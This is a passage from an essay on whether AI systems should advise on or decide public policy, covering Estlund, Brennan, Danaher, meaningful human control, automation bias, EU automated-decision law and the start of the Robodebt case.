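| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back her own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% |
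| Payment by the share of her coins a player contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own returns | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The winning rule also paid people mainly by the share of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal groups, it did not reliably beat the simpler rule based on shares. The human referees were 61 former players who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for each vote they won. The payment gave them a good reason to try, but they had far less practice than the AI system.

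Nobody in this experiment had to state a goal, and people voted after playing under both rules, which would have helped the father who changed his mind. But the researchers had still chosen winning votes as the goal, and three poorer players can outvote a richer one. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority and say that their results do not support "AI government". In the game, the majority had a reason to treat the richest player decently, because when the rule trained on simulated selfish players gave him very little, he stopped contributing and everyone lost. A majority of parents has no such reason to treat the few pupils who care for a sick parent decently, because it needs nothing from them.

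In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Koster and colleagues told an AI system to maximise players' total return in a game about sustaining a shared resource. They studied the rule it found and wrote a similar one that was easier to explain, and players preferred the simpler rule. Total return may have left out something the players cared about.

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a statement that a group can agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024, after experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. An LLM drafts several group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system presents the one with the best combined ranking. The members then criticise that statement, and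 the system revises it.

Members chose the system's statements over a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after using the system. The mediators were participants picked at random, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with professional mediators.

A statement that most of a group can accept may avoid the hard choice. Nearly everyone could accept "schools should limit phones while respecting families' need to stay in touch", but the minister would not learn from it whether to give contact with parents 20% or 25% of the weight.

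### Values laundering

Suppose parliament votes for weights of 45%, 30% and 25%, which favour the ban during lessons. An analyst then notices that the scale for contact with parents has no natural maximum, and decides that 100 points should stand for twice as much contact as before. A full ban now loses 3 points for contact instead of 6, and a ban during lessons loses 0.5 instead of 1. The full ban scores 1.65 and the ban during lessons 1.08, so the recommendation changes to the full ban, even though the ministry can truthfully say that it used parliament's weights.

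Critics call this values laundering, because a contested choice made in a technical setting ends up looking like expertise. It can happen without bad faith, since the analyst has to pick some scale. Hanson says that how to count births, immigrants and emigrants may be among the most difficult choices in defining welfare. In a footnote, he suggests that the measure might give any person anywhere a weight of 10%, and allies, possible children and likely migrants a weight of 50%. Adopting those weights could determine much of a country's immigration policy.

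Defenders of such systems reply that human experts also use weights, but less visibly. When an adviser recommends a ban "on balance", nobody can read his weights or see what he would have recommended with different ones. Hanson cites case studies in which governments used academic experts to justify policies they had already chosen.

Outsiders also struggle to check expert agencies. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of a recent change to the American limit for fine particles in the air. Changing that one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. When the Supreme Court was deliberating over an earlier case about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Caputo argues that AI could help courts, legislators and the public find the assumptions and trade-offs behind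 such decisions.

This reply is strongest for a system with a written formula, because anyone who has the formula can change a weight and run it again. It is weaker for an LLM that answers the minister in a paragraph. But researchers can ask the LLM about a thousand invented schools, which would exhaust a human adviser, and work out which weights best explain its recommendations. Goldberg did much the same with the clinicians' judgements.

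The system could also report what would change its advice. If wellbeing keeps 30% of the weight, the system would recommend the full ban only if contact with parents gets less than about 24%. Members of parliament could debate that figure and whether they would accept the bag searches needed to enforce a full ban. They would then be judging goals and means together, which is a larger role than they have under premise 5.

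## Whether a more accurate system would have the right to decide

Suppose all five premises are true. For thirty years a government has consulted an expert system on every major policy. The system's choices have turned out right in 90 cases out of 100, while parliament's own first choices were right in 65. But the system cannot give reasons for its choices. It now recommends a full phone ban, parliament votes against one, and the minister wonders whether to impose the ban anyway.

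The example assumes that everyone agrees which policies were right. Real governments have no such agreement, and Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science determines what goal a society should optimise for. Even with such agreement, better forecasts can't settle whether the minister has the right to impose the ban. She has excellent reason to believe that it is the best policy, but does that permit her to fine a mother who sends her daughter to school with a phone? Would the mother do wrong by ignoring the ban?

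### Why knowing best may not be enough

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that people may rule because they know best. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

He splits the right to rule into two parts. A government has authority if its commands create a moral duty to obey. It has legitimacy, in his narrow sense, if the process behind a command makes enforcing it morally permissible, in the end by force or prison. The mother's duty is a matter of authority, and the minister's fine is a matter of legitimacy.

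In the chapter *Truth and Despotism*, Estlund breaks the case for epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, into three claims.

1. There are true standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on how anyone made the decision.
2. A few people know these standards better than others do.
3. Their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over the rest.

He accepts the first claim, but only in a minimal sense of "true". If sex discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Anyone who denied even this would have to say that civil rights campaigners were confused to think the law could get justice right or wrong. They would also struggle to explain why countries hold elections. If only fairness mattered, a government could toss a coin between the candidates, and everyone would have equal influence because no one would have any. People want elections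 partly because they expect voters to choose better than a coin would.

He also grants the second claim. It can be true even if no one is infallible and people disagree about who knows best, and it is compatible with owing everyone equal respect. In the thirty-year example, the system takes the place of the few.

He rejects the third. A patient may trust her doctor's expertise, but the doctor's permission to operate comes mainly from her consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its right to rule needs some other basis.

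Estlund proposes that power over other people is legitimate only if it has a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Some views are disqualified, such as the belief that one race may rule another, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, atheists' views would still qualify, so a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing them.

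Estlund's test counts objections only from qualified views, though those views may be mistaken. Some critics will want to count every objection, which would let a racist block a law giving black citizens the vote. Others will want to count only correct objections, which would let whoever happened to hold the true religion impose it on people who had sensible doubts. The test avoids both results, but it requires Estlund to say which views qualify, and he never gives a complete account.

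He thinks that some reasonable citizens will be able to object to any claim that some people are politically wiser than others. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he applied this to the idea of giving economists extra votes. He did not say whether he doubted that economists would vote better, because his argument required only that some reasonable citizens could doubt it.

Estlund argues that the test does not rule out democracy, even though people can reasonably doubt the wisdom of majorities too. He says majority rule needs a lighter justification than unequal votes do, because a majority overrules the minority on one decision at a time, whereas unequal votes place some people permanently under others. Democracy still has to be right more often than a coin toss. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is careful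 and tends to find the truth. On this view, a parliament that is right 65 times out of 100 can bind the mother even when it is wrong and the system is right.

### What thirty years of success would change

Estlund comes closest to discussing a long record when he considers John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes. An opponent can object that the educated are disproportionately rich and white, and that their biases cancel out the benefit of their education. Mill's supporters could fix this by giving the extra votes to a representative sample of the educated. The opponent can still suspect these voters of being more racist than average, which is difficult to measure, or of sharing some harmful trait that nobody has identified yet. Estlund thinks this suspicion is neither crazy nor malicious, given the history of privileged groups in power.

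The mother can suspect the system in the same way. Perhaps it gives too little weight to the interests of children who look after a sick parent, and thirty years of national averages have hidden the harm. Researchers could check for this by giving the system thousands of invented cases, but they could not rule out a fault that nobody had thought of.

But an objection is weak if no evidence could ever overcome it. Estlund assumes that nobody can reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to govern itself better, so evidence must be able to settle some disputes about political wisdom. He asks whether it would eventually be unreasonable to refuse to defer to an arrangement that had been very much better for a very long time. His intuition is that it would not, but he finds it "deeply puzzling" why. His argument is therefore convincing against a new system with a good test score. It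 works against the thirty-year system only if doubt is still reasonable, and his theory does not specify when doubt stops being reasonable.

*Authority and Expertise* gives a different answer, which needs no test of acceptability. It argues that an expert's authority has to make up for some failing in the people who obey, such as poor judgement. A policy of obeying does not make up for that failing if it brings back a very similar problem. Suppose the developer replaces the system with a new version, or a rival company offers one that it claims is right 93 times out of 100. Somebody must decide which system to obey, and a public that is bad at judging school policy may be just as bad at choosing between systems.

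### If results are all that count

Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, shares the approach of people he calls instrumentalists, who hold that a country should have whichever feasible form of government would bring about the best consequences, as judged by impartial moral principles. His earlier chapter, *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (Arneson, 2004), opens with a character in a Brecht play who declares that things belong to the people who are good for them, which is much the same as what instrumentalists think about political power.

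Arneson uses an example based on Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century. A stable Protestant majority passes laws that subordinate Catholics, although every Catholic can vote and speak freely. Such a society is rigidly hierarchical, and its elections are what keep it so. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a democratic procedure is enough. (Estlund doesn't. He accepts that some laws are too unjust to bind anyone.)

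Arneson writes about human governments, but the instrumentalist test doesn't require a ruler to be human, so a system with better results would have a better claim to rule. An ideal of social equality might not rule out such a system either. Arneson discusses Niko Kolodny's version, which requires citizens to have equal influence, even if that means none. If a random process that nobody could manipulate settled every political question, no citizen would stand above another. A system that nobody controlled might meet that requirement for the same reason. But real systems have owners and engineers, who would have influence that the mother lacks.

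Comparing the system's 90 right decisions with parliament's 65 also overstates what the country would gain by obeying the system, because parliament could instead hear its advice and then decide. Suppose parliament rejects 10 of every 100 recommendations, 8 of them right and 2 wrong, and chooses correctly whenever it rejects a wrong one. It then makes 90 − 8 + 2 = 84 right decisions, so giving the system the final say would add only 6.

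The system might also have a 1% chance, over those 100 decisions, of making a disastrous recommendation that parliament would have stopped. If the disaster would be more than 600 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the expected loss is greater than the gain, and parliament should keep the final say. Thirty years without a disaster can't rule out a 1% risk. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* similarly defends democracy as the least dangerous system available because it spreads power out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists another instrumental argument for democracy, that taking part in politics improves citizens' characters, which a count of good and bad policies leaves out.

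Who decides can also affect which policies are possible. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, uses this to argue that greater expertise does not necessarily justify greater authority. Suppose teachers will cooperate with a law parliament has passed but resist orders from an expert system. Parliament might choose between a policy worth 8 points and one worth 7, while the best policy teachers would carry out for the system is worth 6. Even if parliament picks the worse of its two policies, it does better than the system could.

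Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that Estlund has not refuted every form of rule by experts, because people can know best about a few decisions for a limited time without being wiser in general. If parliament gave the system control of school bus timetables for two years, nobody would be permanently subject to anyone else's authority. Estlund's objection would have much less force against this arrangement than against the five-premise argument, which is for giving the system far more control.

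### The right to a competent decision

Jason Brennan, whose work McEvoy drew on, cares about results but also believes people have a right to competent decisions. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he argues that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force through incompetent or morally unreasonable decisions. He imagines one jury that ignores the evidence, another that relies on conspiracy theories and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. He thinks no government should enforce such a verdict, even if the defendant happens to be guilty. Voters also hold power over other people, so Brennan would give the vote only to those who can show that they are competent.

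He concedes that this seems to fail Estlund's test. He thinks it would still be less unjust than letting everyone vote and would probably produce better results, though he admits that nobody knows for sure. He denies committing the expert/boss fallacy, which he describes, in a passage quoted in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, as thinking that expertise is *sufficient* reason for one person to hold power over others. His principle takes power away from the incompetent without giving it to whoever is best.

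Brennan's principle gives less support to rule by the system than it first appears to, because it sets only a minimum standard. If parliament considers the evidence on phone bans carefully and reasonably, it meets that standard, and the system does not gain a right to rule by doing better than parliament.

The principle also applies to each decision separately. If a jury decides many cases properly and one carelessly, the government can't justify the careless conviction by pointing to the jury's record. The mother could object to the phone ban on the same grounds. She knows the system is usually right, but since it gives no reasons, she can't find out whether the ban came from sound analysis or a fault.

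The system's defenders can reply by pointing to its accuracy. One of Brennan's examples of a bad method is a doctor who asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe, and the witchdoctor reads the answer in alphabet soup. The method is wrong because it is highly unreliable, and a system that is right 90 times out of 100 does not have that flaw. But this shows only that the system is a good method in general, not that it worked properly in a particular case.

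### Decisions that people cannot follow

John Danaher's main concern in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is the missing reasons. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part in them. This can happen without a machine seizing power. Danaher distinguishes the worry that governments collect data secretly from opacity, the worry that nobody can understand what the algorithms do with the data.

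He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. A process that treated everyone with respect could also be legitimate while reliably doing harm, if only procedure mattered. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it leaves less room for both.

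Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. A program puts each item wherever there is shelf space, rather than keeping books with books, and records its barcode. This wastes less space, and the workers know roughly why the company does it, but they can't find anything unless the program directs them. He fears that people will come to depend on programs for public decisions in the same way, through a series of steps that each look sensible.

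He thinks people must be able to examine and challenge the factors a system uses, though not every detail. Knowing only its purpose, for example that it picks out likely tax evaders, would not be enough. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers may be unable to interpret, and many programs interact to produce a single result.

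Danaher does not conclude that governments should give up algorithmic systems. Tax offices are short of staff, and algorithms can find patterns that officials miss. He discusses Tal Zarsky's argument that automation may protect minorities from officials' hidden biases. Zarsky suggests that the privileged majority are uneasy about automation partly because they lose officials who were biased in their favour. Danaher takes this seriously but notes that programmers can build their own biases into a system.

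He considers four remedies and doubts that any would work alone. Human review, which European law already required for some automated decisions, fails if no reviewer can interpret the system. If only specialists can interpret it, they would end up ruling in place of the algorithm. Drugs or implants might help more people think as well as the cleverest do today, but even the cleverest can't understand some systems. Citizens could film the officials who watch them, but the footage wouldn't explain how an algorithm works.

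The fourth remedy is to give everyone an AI assistant. Danaher objects that companies and governments would have far more data, that most people would depend on others to build their assistants, and that an assistant can help someone without her understanding anything. He describes chess contests in which people teamed up with computers, and top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine. He also considers merging human minds with computers, which he calls fanciful. He ends up hoping, without much confidence, for a combination of human review and enhancement.

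The assistant looks more useful now than it did in 2016, because anyone can ask an LLM what a long regulation means. But it would not help much with the thirty-year system. An LLM could give the mother ten plausible reasons for a phone ban, but they might all be unrelated to why the system recommended it.

A common reply to Danaher is that government is already opaque. Few citizens could explain the American limit on fine particles in the air, for example. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise that we should improve on if we can. He also worries that data-mining will widen the gap between those who run the systems and everyone else.

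The reply shows that legitimacy, on his account, has to come in degrees, or hardly any modern government would have it. But a 200-page explanation that most people never read is still better than none, because another specialist can find a mistake in it and a court can ask the agency to defend it. If the thirty-year system started giving reasons that outsiders could check, much of Danaher's objection would disappear, but Estlund's would remain, because the mother could understand every reason and still ask who made the system boss.

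### Acceptance and legitimacy

In the experiments with the coin-sharing game and the Habermas Machine, people preferred the AI system's work more often than that of human referees or mediators. But the participants were volunteers playing for small sums or discussing questions whose answers nobody would enforce. Their choices are weak evidence of how the mother would react to a binding order without reasons.

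Even a referendum in favour of the system would not settle whether it had the right to decide, because Estlund's test depends on what qualified points of view could accept rather than what people do accept. Suppose 85% of parents are happy to obey the system, but the other 15% reasonably fear that it overlooks children like theirs. By his test, the majority's approval does not remove that objection. If 60% rejected the system because it gave equal weight to children of a race they despised, their objection would not count, because their point of view would not be qualified.

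He takes seriously the idea that any refusal should count, because in some matters it does. For example, nobody may touch a person sexually without consent, however irrational the refusal. If one person's refusal could also block a law, almost no law would be legitimate.

Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for someone to refuse to accept an authority, she has a duty to obey it even if she refuses. He thinks this is true of juries, because a world without public criminal justice would be a humanitarian disaster. The system's supporters could similarly argue that it would be wrong to refuse a system that saved thousands of lives a year. Estlund's defence, which he offers only as a conjecture, is that no undemocratic arrangement would serve justice better from every qualified point of view.

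Arneson thinks public opinion affects what is possible. He distinguishes the best government a country could have if enough people were persuaded from the best change that enough people would support with their present beliefs. A survey helps to identify only the second, since people might oppose the system that would produce the best results or support one that would do harm.

People may also accept a system only because they are used to it. After thirty years, most parents might agree to whatever it recommended, including the 10 recommendations in every 100 that were wrong.

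## Forms of human control and what the law requires

A parliament that refuses to let the system rule may still want to use it under human control. Human control could mean that an official approves every decision, or only that somebody could switch the system off. European law requires some kinds of human control over decisions about individuals, such as a refused benefits claim, but its rules on automated decisions barely apply to a general policy such as the phone ban.

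### Control as a loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly within reach and then reliably achieve them. Someone who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do.

Achieving a goal usually takes a loop of observing, comparing, deciding and acting. Suppose the minister wants no more than 5% of pupils to use phones in lessons. Her inspectors observe how many do. She compares the figure with her goal, decides what to change and acts, perhaps by sending schools more lockers. The inspectors then check whether it worked. Chin and colleagues treat the comparison as part of the decision, but an older version of the loop from management theory lists it separately. Listing it separately is useful here because people often see a system's results without having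 a standard to compare them with.

A loop can also be too slow or too weak. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year and a heater that can't keep a room warm in a blizzard. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A powerful heater is no help in a blizzard if somebody has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, an official who is free to reverse any decision has no effect on the result if she never reverses one, even when it is wrong.

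### Five forms of control

The table applies five forms of control to an invented benefits office whose system handles 100,000 claims a year.

| Form of control | What the person must know | Time needed | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | The claimant's circumstances and the rules | Minutes for every claim | A disability missing from one file | A refusal rate twice as high in one town |
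| Monitoring with a power to intervene | What normal results look like | Constant attention and a quick reaction | A software fault that suddenly triples refusals | A fault present since the first day |
| Hearing appeals | The case, the claimant's side and the system's reasons | An hour or more, but only for disputed claims | A refusal that the claimant knows is wrong | A payment to someone who is not entitled to it |
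| Setting objectives | What people value and what each choice of weights leads to | Months, every few years | Too much weight on preventing fraud | A disability missing from one file |
| Replacing or switching off the system | Whether the alternative would do better | Minutes to switch off, months to prepare | Frequent mistakes that nobody can explain | Rare mistakes behind a good overall record |

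Approving each decision takes a lot of staff time if officials do it properly. At ten minutes a claim, it takes almost 17,000 hours a year, the work of about ten people. At one minute a claim, one person could do it all, but she would barely have time to read the system's recommendation. The phone ban is a single decision, so the minister can spend six months on it. She may notice that the recommendation relies on searching pupils' bags, but she is much less likely to notice that its forecast for test scores is wrong.

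A monitor has to act before the harm is done. If refusals in one town jump from 20% to 60% on a Monday, she has until payment day to stop them. With the phone ban she has more time, but the results are harder to interpret. A minister who had checked the American schools that used phone pouches every month might have dropped the policy before the early disciplinary problems faded.

Appeals correct mistakes only when people complain. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 2,000 claims a year and wrongly pays 1,600. If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals, and they all win, appeals correct 200 of the 3,600 mistakes. A mother can also appeal if the system refuses to exempt her diabetic son from a phone ban, but she can't appeal against the ban itself, except perhaps in court.

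High-level control is people's power to set objectives, choose and replace systems, and withdraw their authority, without deciding individual cases. This is slightly more control than the five-premise argument leaves to people. It is the best way to deal with a system that does exactly what parliament asked and harms people as a result. But the benefits office can switch off its system only if it has a replacement, because otherwise staff would be left with more than 8,000 claims each month. The minister could more easily stop consulting a system about phones, because she needs its advice only occasionally.

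### When control counts as meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control, but what it required was unclear. For example, an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack but has little control over it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control and also applies them to automated systems other than weapons.

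The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well, but researchers found that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

A benefits system could fail in the same way. Suppose past fraudsters often applied at night, so the system refuses claims that arrive after midnight. It may be right more often than not, but it will refuse a nurse who fills in the form after a late shift, for a reason no legislator intended. The office could test for this by submitting the same claim at a different hour and checking that the result stays the same. It could then change the claimant's income, which should sometimes change the result.

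The relevant reasons need not be those of the official who uses the system. A system that applies parliament's rules when the official would rather favour a friend can still be under human control. A system under human control can also pursue a bad goal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer necessary conditions for control and do not claim that control makes a system good. People who disagree about which reasons matter will also disagree about whether a system meets the condition.

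The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who properly understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for it. That person doesn't have to be present when things go wrong. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Similarly, an official with forty claims on her desk may be unable to spot the midnight rule, and the responsibility may lie with the manager who bought the system without testing it.

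A system can therefore meet both conditions without anyone approving its individual decisions, and having an official sign every letter doesn't guarantee that an office meets either one. This is a better test than counting the people involved, but it is more useful for identifying who is responsible than for determining what happens next, so the nurse may learn that the manager was to blame and still not get her money.

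### Why a better system may get worse supervision

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people supervise a system worse as it becomes more reliable. They built on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that engineers give a decision to a computer because it decides better than a person, and then ask a person to check whether it decided well. She added that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a screen for no more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

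Zerilli and colleagues worried most about automation bias and complacency. Most of their evidence came from aviation, shipping, driving and industry, but they saw no reason to expect judges or benefits officials to behave differently.

Some invented figures show how much it could matter if officials check less carefully as systems improve. Suppose an early benefits system gets 10,000 of its 100,000 claims wrong. The official doesn't trust it, so she checks carefully and catches 80% of the mistakes, which leaves 2,000. A better system gets only 2,000 wrong, but she now trusts it more and catches just 10%, which leaves 1,800. Although the system makes 80% fewer mistakes, the office makes only 10% fewer. If a third system gets 500 wrong, the office will make far fewer mistakes than before even if nobody checks the claims.

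The danger is therefore greatest with systems that are good enough to trust but still make serious mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that a system should generally not take over all or part of a high-stakes decision unless it is clearly better at it than a person. They made an exception for tools so plainly imperfect that people stay alert when using them. They gave scores that predict reoffending as an example, though judges have not always used such scores well.

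Their main proposal was to divide each decision between the system and people. The system would handle the parts it can do almost perfectly, without human intervention, while people handle the parts that need judgement or a conversation, so that they do real work instead of watching a screen. This partly agrees with premise 4, because officials would not overrule the system on its own part of the job.

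One example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which pays for treatment after accidents. It handled about 2 million claims a year and accepted around 96%. Its new system, which used data from 12 million earlier claims, would immediately accept simple claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and pass complicated ones, such as one for several severe injuries from a car crash, to staff. The system could accept a claim but not decline one, so its mistakes might cost the corporation money but could not deprive an injured person of treatment.

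The invented benefits office could copy this. If the system granted the 60,000 clearest claims by itself, the same ten people could spend 25 minutes on each of the other 40,000 instead of ten minutes on every claim. But officials would know they were seeing only claims the system had declined to approve, and might treat the claimants as suspects. And if the system passed one group's claims to the staff more often, that group would wait longer for its money.

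The decision on the phone ban is harder to divide between the system and the minister. The system could predict the ban's effects and leave her to judge the bag searches, but she would still have to decide how much to trust the predictions.

When people do have to monitor a system, Zerilli and colleagues liked the idea of "catch trials", in which the office deliberately inserts mistakes. If the office plants 50 faulty decisions and the official finds five, she is probably missing most of the real ones too. They were less hopeful about adding a second supervisor, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task. The child-protection teams described earlier did well as a group, but their members were discussing each family, which is different from monitoring the same screen.

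### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law permits it. Under the first two exceptions, people can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits office would usually rely on the third exception, which requires the law to contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, including health data.

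Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an office might try to avoid it by paying somebody to click "approve". European regulators' guidance tries to prevent this by requiring meaningful involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warns in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many risks of discrimination are similar whether a decision is fully or partly automated. An official may simply approve the computer's recommendation because she lacks time or skill, or wants to avoid blame.

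The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, claiming trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and the lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

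The judgment also matters for public offices. If officials refuse nearly everyone to whom the benefits system gives a low score, the system has probably made the decision, even if an official signs the letter. It is less clear how closely officials must follow a score before Article 22 applies. For example, a European court might have to decide whether judges who reject about a quarter of the recommendations they see, as the Wisconsin judges did, are independent enough for Article 22 not to apply.

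In 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how the credit-checking company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The tighter limits remain for sensitive data. A benefits claim based only on income would come under the relaxed rules, but a request to keep a phone because of diabetes would face the tighter limits because it involves health data. The Act treats a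 decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how companies design "high-risk" systems and what the people supervising them can do. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They are also supposed to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

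Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

This gives the minister's critics little to use against the ban itself. Article 22 applies to decisions about particular people, but a ban for every school is a general rule. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not seem to include advising a minister on education policy. The minister could copy an LLM's recommendation into her bill, and the main human control would be parliament's vote.

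### Do these rules legitimise bad systems?

Green (2021), a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and doubts that any of the usual approaches work. An agency can comply with a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who changes nothing. Rules that emphasise officials' freedom to overrule the algorithm work only if officials know when to do so. Requirements for "meaningful" oversight work only if explanations and training enable people to find an algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence does not show that they do.

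His more serious charge is that such rules can do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt a faulty algorithm, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. When the algorithm does go wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person. He also noted that overseers often have many cases to review and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

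Green proposes moving most of the oversight from individual officials to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could then use the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. The benefits office, for example, would have to test whether its officials correct more mistakes than they add. If they did not, the office could not present them as a safeguard.

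This is a better standard than asking whether a person is involved. But it applies mainly before the agency starts using the system, and it judges the system by its average results. The agency could pass every test and still refuse a man's claim because his disability is missing from his file. He needs someone to look at his case, even if reviewers do little good on average. Public approval has limits too, because a committee with fifty algorithms to consider may check the agency's evidence as carelessly as a tired official checks a claim.

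The existing rules are also worth keeping because they give people a legal claim. The woman in the SCHUFA case had a claim to bring to court because of Article 22, and the court looked at what the score did in practice. Without that rule, SCHUFA could have given everyone the answer it gave her. Some human reviewers also improve results, as the child-protection workers probably did, and a general repeal would remove any duty to keep such reviewers.

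Green's criticism can be reconciled with the case for the rules because they concern different uses of human oversight. Having an official oversee a system is poor evidence that the system is safe, and no agency should be able to defend a bad algorithm by pointing to that official. But the official may be the only person who can correct an error in someone's file. A government could therefore require proof that human oversight works before relying on it as a safeguard, and still give people the right to reach an official without that proof.

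### Who the control is for

Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that most research on human oversight is about the official who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand it, question it and help change it.

Article 14 mostly gives powers to officials. It lets an official reverse a refusal, but the claimant can't make her do so. If she is too busy to read the decisions and approves them all, her signature protects the office, which can say that a human decided. It may not protect her, because she takes the blame for a system she couldn't have corrected. Monitoring can protect claimants when something goes wrong for many of them, but a monitor who looks only at weekly totals won't see individual files.

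High-level control protects people mainly as voters. *Justice by Algorithm* argues for "meaningful public control" over the use of algorithms in criminal sentencing, even if they become as capable as human judges, partly because a sentence also expresses condemnation. Such control could let a country's voters reject a system they find objectionable, but it would do little for a small group that other voters don't notice, such as pupils who care for a sick parent.

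An appeal is different because the person affected by the decision can start it and bring facts the system lacked. An explanation helps her most if it tells her what would have changed the result. Researchers call the ability to act on this information "recourse". For example, if a claimant learns that the system would have paid her if her recorded savings were £500 lower, she can check the figure and may find that it includes her daughter's account. But Ji notes that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the target. The claimant can use the explanation to show that she meets the savings limit, but not to argue that the limit is unfair.

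An appeal's usefulness depends on how it is run. The official who hears it should be able to change the result, and should ideally form a view before seeing the system's score. A claimant who needs the money for rent also needs an answer within days. The office should treat each successful appeal as a reason to look for the same mistake in other cases. If the nurse wins because of the midnight rule, the office can find everyone else whom the system refused for applying late at night, including those who never complained.

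## Whether human control lasts once decisions are handed over

Appeals like the nurse's change a system only if the office responds to repeated losses. In Australia, tribunals repeatedly ruled against an automated scheme for reclaiming benefits, but the government kept using it for more than two years. Under the five-premise argument, people give up the choice of means but keep control of the goals, though they could stop using that control while still formally having it.

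### How Robodebt worked

The scheme, later known as Robodebt, began in July 2015 and was meant to find people who had been overpaid benefits in any year since 2010–11. A computer compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If someone did not supply payslips, the computer often divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

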